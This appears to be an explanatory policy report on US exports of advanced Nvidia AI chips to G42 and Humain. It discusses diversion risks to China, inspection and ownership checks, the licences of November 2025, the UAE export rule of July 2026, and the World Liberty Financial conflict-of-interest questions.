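In the simplest case, a Gulf company obtains a licence, takes delivery of the chips and sells some to a broker, who ships them to China through another country under a false description. A front company could also place the order, so the chips never reach the data centre named in the paperwork.

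A licence condition can forbid resale and let the US government punish a buyer that violates it, but officials still have to discover the violation. Nvidia or a server maker can check the customer before the sale and reject a known smuggler. This check is much less useful against a new front company with no record, or an honest buyer whose employee later steals chips.

Inspection fills part of the gap. G42 and Humain have relatively few, large sites, which makes them easier to check than hundreds of small buyers. But the newsletter ChinaTalk objected that an inspector who only counts racks will not notice if someone has replaced the chips inside with dummies. The inspector would need to open servers and check serial numbers, or test whether the machines still work. Someone could also remove chips between visits, so SemiAnalysis, which generally supported the deals, wanted unannounced inspections.

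Nvidia itself had suggested software that reports each chip's location, which would allow monitoring between inspectors' visits. SemiAnalysis warned that someone with physical access to a chip could easily make it report a false location. Location reports might help inspectors decide where to look first, but they could not replace the visits.

The United States may not have enough inspectors. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a Washington think tank, described the enforcing agency as understaffed and underfunded. ChinaTalk's editor recalled Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, saying in 2022 that only two people carried out the department's site inspections in China. That number is old, and China's government can obstruct the visits, so it is weak evidence about what inspectors could do in the Gulf.

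Huang's argument that the systems are too heavy to smuggle also has limits. He was describing Nvidia's largest systems, which contain as many as 72 GPUs. Humain's cloud uses the HGX B300, a much smaller server with eight GPUs. Smugglers could not carry a two-ton rack in luggage, but they could ship it by ordinary freight, which is how it reaches the Gulf.

Huang's point about self-monitoring seems stronger for G42 and Humain than for a front company set up for a single purchase. The two firms have spent heavily on data centres and need American approval for each new generation of chips. They would risk their investment and future approvals by selling a few thousand chips on the black market.

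### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can use chips in the Gulf without moving them. It can open an account with a cloud provider, send its data and code over the network, train a model and download the result. An inspector checking for missing chips would not detect this. ChinaTalk considered such remote access far more likely than physical diversion and criticised Sacks for not addressing it.

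Until November 2026, generally only a licence condition could stop such rentals, and the operator had to know who its customers were to comply with one.

SemiAnalysis recommended strict identity checks for anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power. These checks should catch a Chinese company that signs up under its own name or a name on an American blacklist, but they can miss an intermediary that looks legitimate. Even TSMC, a sophisticated supplier, failed to find out that it was supplying Huawei through a shell company, which SemiAnalysis names as Sophgo. A customer could also split its work among several accounts to keep each below the threshold.

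Inspectors can help here if they examine billing records, access logs and the ownership of large customers. This is slower and more intrusive than counting equipment, and cloud companies have commercial reasons to protect their customers' data. Sacks's phrase "trust but verify" could cover such an audit, although his example was only of an auditor counting racks.

SemiAnalysis thought fears of diversion from the UAE were overplayed, partly because American companies would operate or use most of the chips there. The same reasoning applies to Amazon's planned site in Riyadh, but less well to the part of Humain's cloud that it runs for Saudi ministries and other customers.

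### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also set up or buy a subsidiary outside China and have it order the chips. The subsidiary installs them in a data centre in, say, Singapore or the Gulf, and its parent uses them remotely without having to smuggle them into China.

The licence rules cover any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever it operates. An exporter that checks the buyer's ownership should therefore identify an openly Chinese subsidiary and stop the sale unless BIS approves it.

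Ownership is easier to hide than a building full of servers. Company records can list a nominee, someone who holds shares on another's behalf, as the owner. A firm may also have no Chinese parent but be controlled by someone secretly working with Chinese customers or the Chinese state. Inspectors at its data centre could confirm that the chips had arrived and were running, but not who benefited from them.

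The subsidiary can avoid the purchase rules by renting computing power from G42, Humain or another provider. The cloud operator then has to trace who owns the customer, which its registered address does not show. A useful licence condition would cover subsidiaries and intermediaries as well as companies based in China, and require the operator to check ownership again whenever it changes.

### Smuggling cases and Huang's testimony

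Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion was already doubtful in May 2025. Droulers noted that concerns about Nvidia shipments had led to an investigation in Singapore. That was a reason to look further before ruling out smuggling, though it did not prove that any had occurred.

Evidence that chips could reach China grew in 2026, when authorities in the United States and Taiwan brought a series of cases over the diversion of Nvidia-powered hardware to the mainland. Techstrong.it (2026), which reported the cases, puts the smuggling scandals at $2.5 billion. Taiwanese prosecutors had just begun the island's first formal crackdown on illicit exports of AI hardware when Huang arrived for a trade show. He urged Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, to tighten its export compliance.

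These cases weaken the claim that AI servers are too bulky to smuggle. They are less useful for estimating how often a large, closely watched Gulf data centre would lose its chips. By then the Trump administration had also given some Chinese companies a legal alternative by clearing sales of Nvidia's older H200 to approved firms, although Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that those licences had not yet produced any revenue (The Next Web, 2026). China still had reason to seek the more powerful Blackwell chips that the Gulf was buying.

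The question of hidden control also reached Nvidia through Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) reported that Washington was about to put the company on its trade blacklist because of its ties to an espionage investigation involving Nvidia. Reuters described Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, Alice Huang, as an alleged spy for Beijing with whom Jensen Huang had had a relationship. Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

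If the allegation about Megaspeed's shareholder is true, a check for a Chinese headquarters would not have revealed the most important fact about the company. But a planned blacklisting is not a court finding, and the allegation alone does not show that Megaspeed's chips went to China or that Chinese companies used them.

Jensen Huang changed his position on smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. He testified that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lawmakers signalled that their investigation would continue.

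The next day, Nvidia disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls. The company said in its filing that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported personal relationships, according to AFP's *Nvidia admits control failures as Trump defends Huang* (2026). The weaknesses make it harder to rely on Huang's assurance that the industry can monitor itself, although they concern financial controls and are not evidence of illegal exports.

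None of this evidence shows that chips were diverted from G42 or Humain after May 2025. The cases concern other companies, and they support the critics' view that smuggling is a real problem more than they support any accusation against these two buyers. The lack of a known case is only modest reassurance, because Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in the last days of 2025 and smuggling cases may take years to reach court. Renting chips to a Chinese company might leave no court record, since it was often legal for most of this period.

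## The licences of November 2025 and the UAE rule of July 2026

For six months after the May 2025 announcements, the US government licensed no AI chips for G42 or Humain. In November it approved a limited number for both companies, with conditions. In July 2026 it let G42 and a list of other buyers bring AI chips into the UAE without a licence, and therefore without licence conditions.

### Six months without a licence

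The end of the Diffusion Rule removed the caps on chip sales, but sales still needed permission, and officials disagreed about whether to give it. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials feared China could gain access to American technology through the UAE and were still weighing whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that some hawks in the administration also worried that China's military could benefit from computing equipment or AI systems in either Gulf state.

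The UAE's investment pledges were another cause of delay. The Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil them, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

By the autumn of 2025, BIS had cleared Microsoft, Oracle and other American companies to use advanced chips in UAE projects, but G42 was still waiting for approval. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions". In October, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42 said it had the protocols to house the chips safely and to own them.

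### The November licences

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports to both Gulf companies. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both "are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, which could be read as 35,000 between them. But Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported 35,000 each, based on the department's emailed statement, and Hawkins also attributes the per-company figure to the department. The two licences therefore covered the equivalent of up to 70,000 GB300s.

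Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish them, and Bloomberg's sources declined to describe them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements when it announced the approvals, so some details may have been unsettled. Just Security later wrote that the licences limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. If so, they covered remote use, which an inspector counting server racks would miss, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits were or whether anyone checked compliance.

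The 35,000 chips licensed for G42 were about a third of the 100,000 a year in the draft agreement of May 2025. G42 (2025) welcomed the licence as a move "from planning to deployment" and named Stargate UAE among the projects it would speed up. But deliveries were slow. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of undisclosed size had reached the company before the rules changed in July 2026.

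### G42's offer to be monitored

In February 2026, G42 announced that it would build a monitoring system for its American chips. The system would verify where the chips were and who physically controlled them, and continuously show how customers were using them, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and critical minerals.

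Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a House hearing the next day. He said it would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, and could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Such a system could do more than an inspector's visits because it would also watch for misuse over the network. But G42 had announced only an "intent to develop and implement" it, and Helberg described it as a voluntary pilot. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff objected in *American National Security FOR SALE* that G42 would be helping to define the standards it had to meet.

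Helberg also testified that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties to China, and that American officials had done "very thorough due diligence". The Senate staff cite two press reports that make his claims harder to accept without evidence. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Biden-era intelligence officials believed G42 had supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Such a transfer takes the investments off G42's books but may leave them with people close to the company.

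### What the July rule changed

The rule took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 and from D:3, which marks concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and put it in A:5. That move alone would have ended the AI chip licence requirement for the UAE, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a list of approved recipients, as the Federal Register text shows.

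The same list controls access to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers goods including some military items, commercial satellites and civil nuclear technology.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
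| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | The promise covers semiconductors and servers |
| Other companies | Licence | No | May apply to join the list |

An ordinary Emirati company still needs a licence, although some coverage gave the impression that the UAE as a whole no longer needed them. Squire Patton Boggs corrected this, explaining that BIS must approve a company by name. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise describes AI chip access as limited to approved entities.

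The exemption could nevertheless cover most of the trade. The draft of May 2025 divided the UAE's whole allowance between G42 and American companies, and the list now includes G42 and eight of the largest American technology companies. Eastland and King pointed out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule also sets no cap on how many chips these companies can buy.

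The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list, so G42 cannot pass its servers to an unlisted company without a licence. This condition probably does little to restrict rentals of computing power, since BIS had long held that supplying it over a network was not an export. Approved buyers must still comply with Part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for certain uses and users, even for items that would not normally need one.

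Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS must then notify the applicant within five days. The text gives the Defense and Energy departments no role in the decision.

BIS said that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply through the same process to keep their approval. It did not define a US company. An American headquarters might be enough, as it is for the eight companies on the list, or BIS might expect American owners. The penalty for missing the deadline is mild, because Commerce could approve G42 again as an Emirati company within about a month.

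### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The bureau also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its renewed promise to match its AI investments with investments in American data centres. In the rule, the bureau put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, called the UAE a regional leader in export controls, and noted that one of the bureau's export control officers works there.

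The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, so its status cannot explain the timing. The war seems a better explanation. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the campaign began. They pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Support in a war is a reason to reward an ally, but it is not evidence that the ally can keep chips away from China. Only the claims about Emirati export controls are relevant to that question, and BIS published little to support them.

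Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as "inaccurate". The company argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026: *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 credited "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations" and promised to keep rigorous safeguards. Andrew Feldman, who runs the American chipmaker Cerebras, called it good policy to keep supportive countries within the American technology ecosystem. Feldman has an interest in the rule because G42 has invested in Cerebras and wants to buy its chips.

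### The objections

Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against giving the UAE this access, but the administration went ahead, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Politico's sources were three former officials who knew of the internal reports and two other people. Their account suggests that the 2025 disagreement had persisted and that political leaders had overruled one side. It is hard to judge how much evidence of diversion the staff had without seeing their reports.

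Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, predicted that the UAE would become one of the world's most important centres of AI computing power and "a backdoor for China". McGuire added that the sales would worsen an already extreme shortage of AI chips in the United States.

Just Security focused on the security terms that ended with the licences. G42 could now buy chips without the limits on Chinese remote access and the other terms that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. The US government would also have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which would make it harder to protect the weights of American AI models from theft. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

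This is the strongest criticism of the rule. It holds even if G42 is trustworthy, because BIS did not make G42's monitoring system a condition of approval. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives Washington important leverage over the company. Washington has no similar leverage over the Emirati armed forces, whose approval has no end date. The armed forces' exemption may matter more than G42's to critics who worried in 2025 about how the UAE itself would use the chips.

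Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 5 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She objected that the UAE, unlike every other A:5 country, belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls, and called the country a leading hub for the illicit shipment of technology to China and the Middle East. She asked for any analysis that Commerce had done of these risks. The rule approves G42 for chips only, so Warren overstated its scope when she wrote that G42 had gained licence-free access to "other sensitive U.S. technology" as well as AI chips.

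Two weeks later, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick what the UAE had changed in its conduct towards China to earn the upgrade. They also requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on diversion and asked whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had signed off, with answers due by 2 September (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). These are reasonable questions about a decision that BIS exempted from public comment, although both letters come from the president's political opponents.

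### The World Liberty Financial stake

Warren, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks also suspected that business dealings with the president's family had influenced the decision. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024. Its other founders include Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

On 31 January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The parties made the deal on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. Senate Banking Democrats, whose account relies largely on press reports, name the buyer as Aryam Investment 1. They put the up-front payments at $187 million or more to Trump family entities and $31 million or more to the Witkoff family. Two G42 officials, chief executive Peng Xiao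 and general counsel Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment.

In a separate transaction, World Liberty announced in May 2025 that the fund MGX would use USD1, the company's stablecoin, to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold a fixed value, here one dollar, and its issuer can earn interest on the money that backs it. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% yield on $2 billion would produce $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. Fourteen months after the announcement, BIS promised MGX a favourable review in a single sentence of a 17-page rule, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

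The reporting supports the existence of the stake, the sums and the order of events, but it is an inference that the money influenced the chip decisions. Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly brought up chip exports in meetings with American officials after the investment, but he had also sought chips from the Biden administration. In February 2026, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate whether conflicts of interest had informed Trump's decision to approve "500,000 advanced AI chips". That number comes from the draft agreement of May 2025. The only approval for G42 known by February 2026 was for 35,000 chips.

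The same month, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee raised the World Liberty purchase with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a reply on Trump's behalf that his assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and that he has no conflicts of interest. Such a trust changes who manages the assets but does not stop his family from profiting, and his sons helped found the company in question.

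According to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), Helberg gave Democrats a better answer in February. He said their suspicion assumed the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, "which is totally not true because we want to export AI chips". The November licences fit this explanation. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for a modest allowance, and Humain, a Saudi company with no known part in that deal, received the same number of chips on the same day.

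The July rule fits it less well. Helberg had testified that he knew of no plans to authorise chips beyond the quota in the 2025 agreement, and five months later BIS removed the numerical limits only for approved buyers in the UAE. The UAE's help in the war could explain that special treatment without any improper influence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty representatives or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. No investigation has found improper conduct by any party.

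### American ownership, remote access and Congress

Emirati officials had indicated that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. By September 2026 its executives were holding exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies or setting up a new entity in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own minority stakes.

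The rule lets G42 apply for fresh approval as an Emirati company, so a sale to American owners is not its only option, though TNW presents American ownership as the only arrangement that would spare G42 from renewing its access. American ownership would give Washington more authority over the company. The owners' control over its data centres would depend on voting rights and on whether Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman.

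The government restored some protection against Chinese use on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a new BIS regulation requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The July rule left end-use restrictions like this one in force even for approved buyers, so G42 and the eight American companies probably need a licence for chips they intend to rent to Chinese customers on a large scale. The new regulation addresses part of Just Security's complaint about remote access, but it does not restore the reporting requirements that came with G42's licence.

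Congress could impose stricter terms. When BIS announced the UAE rule in July, lawmakers were considering several bills to tighten controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, despite strong opposition from the White House and the chip industry. By 3 December they were considering chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

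Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, three months before G42's approval expires. Kamlager-Dove had already planned to investigate the UAE chip deal once the party regained its House majority. A committee chair can call hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent, but a new chip law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
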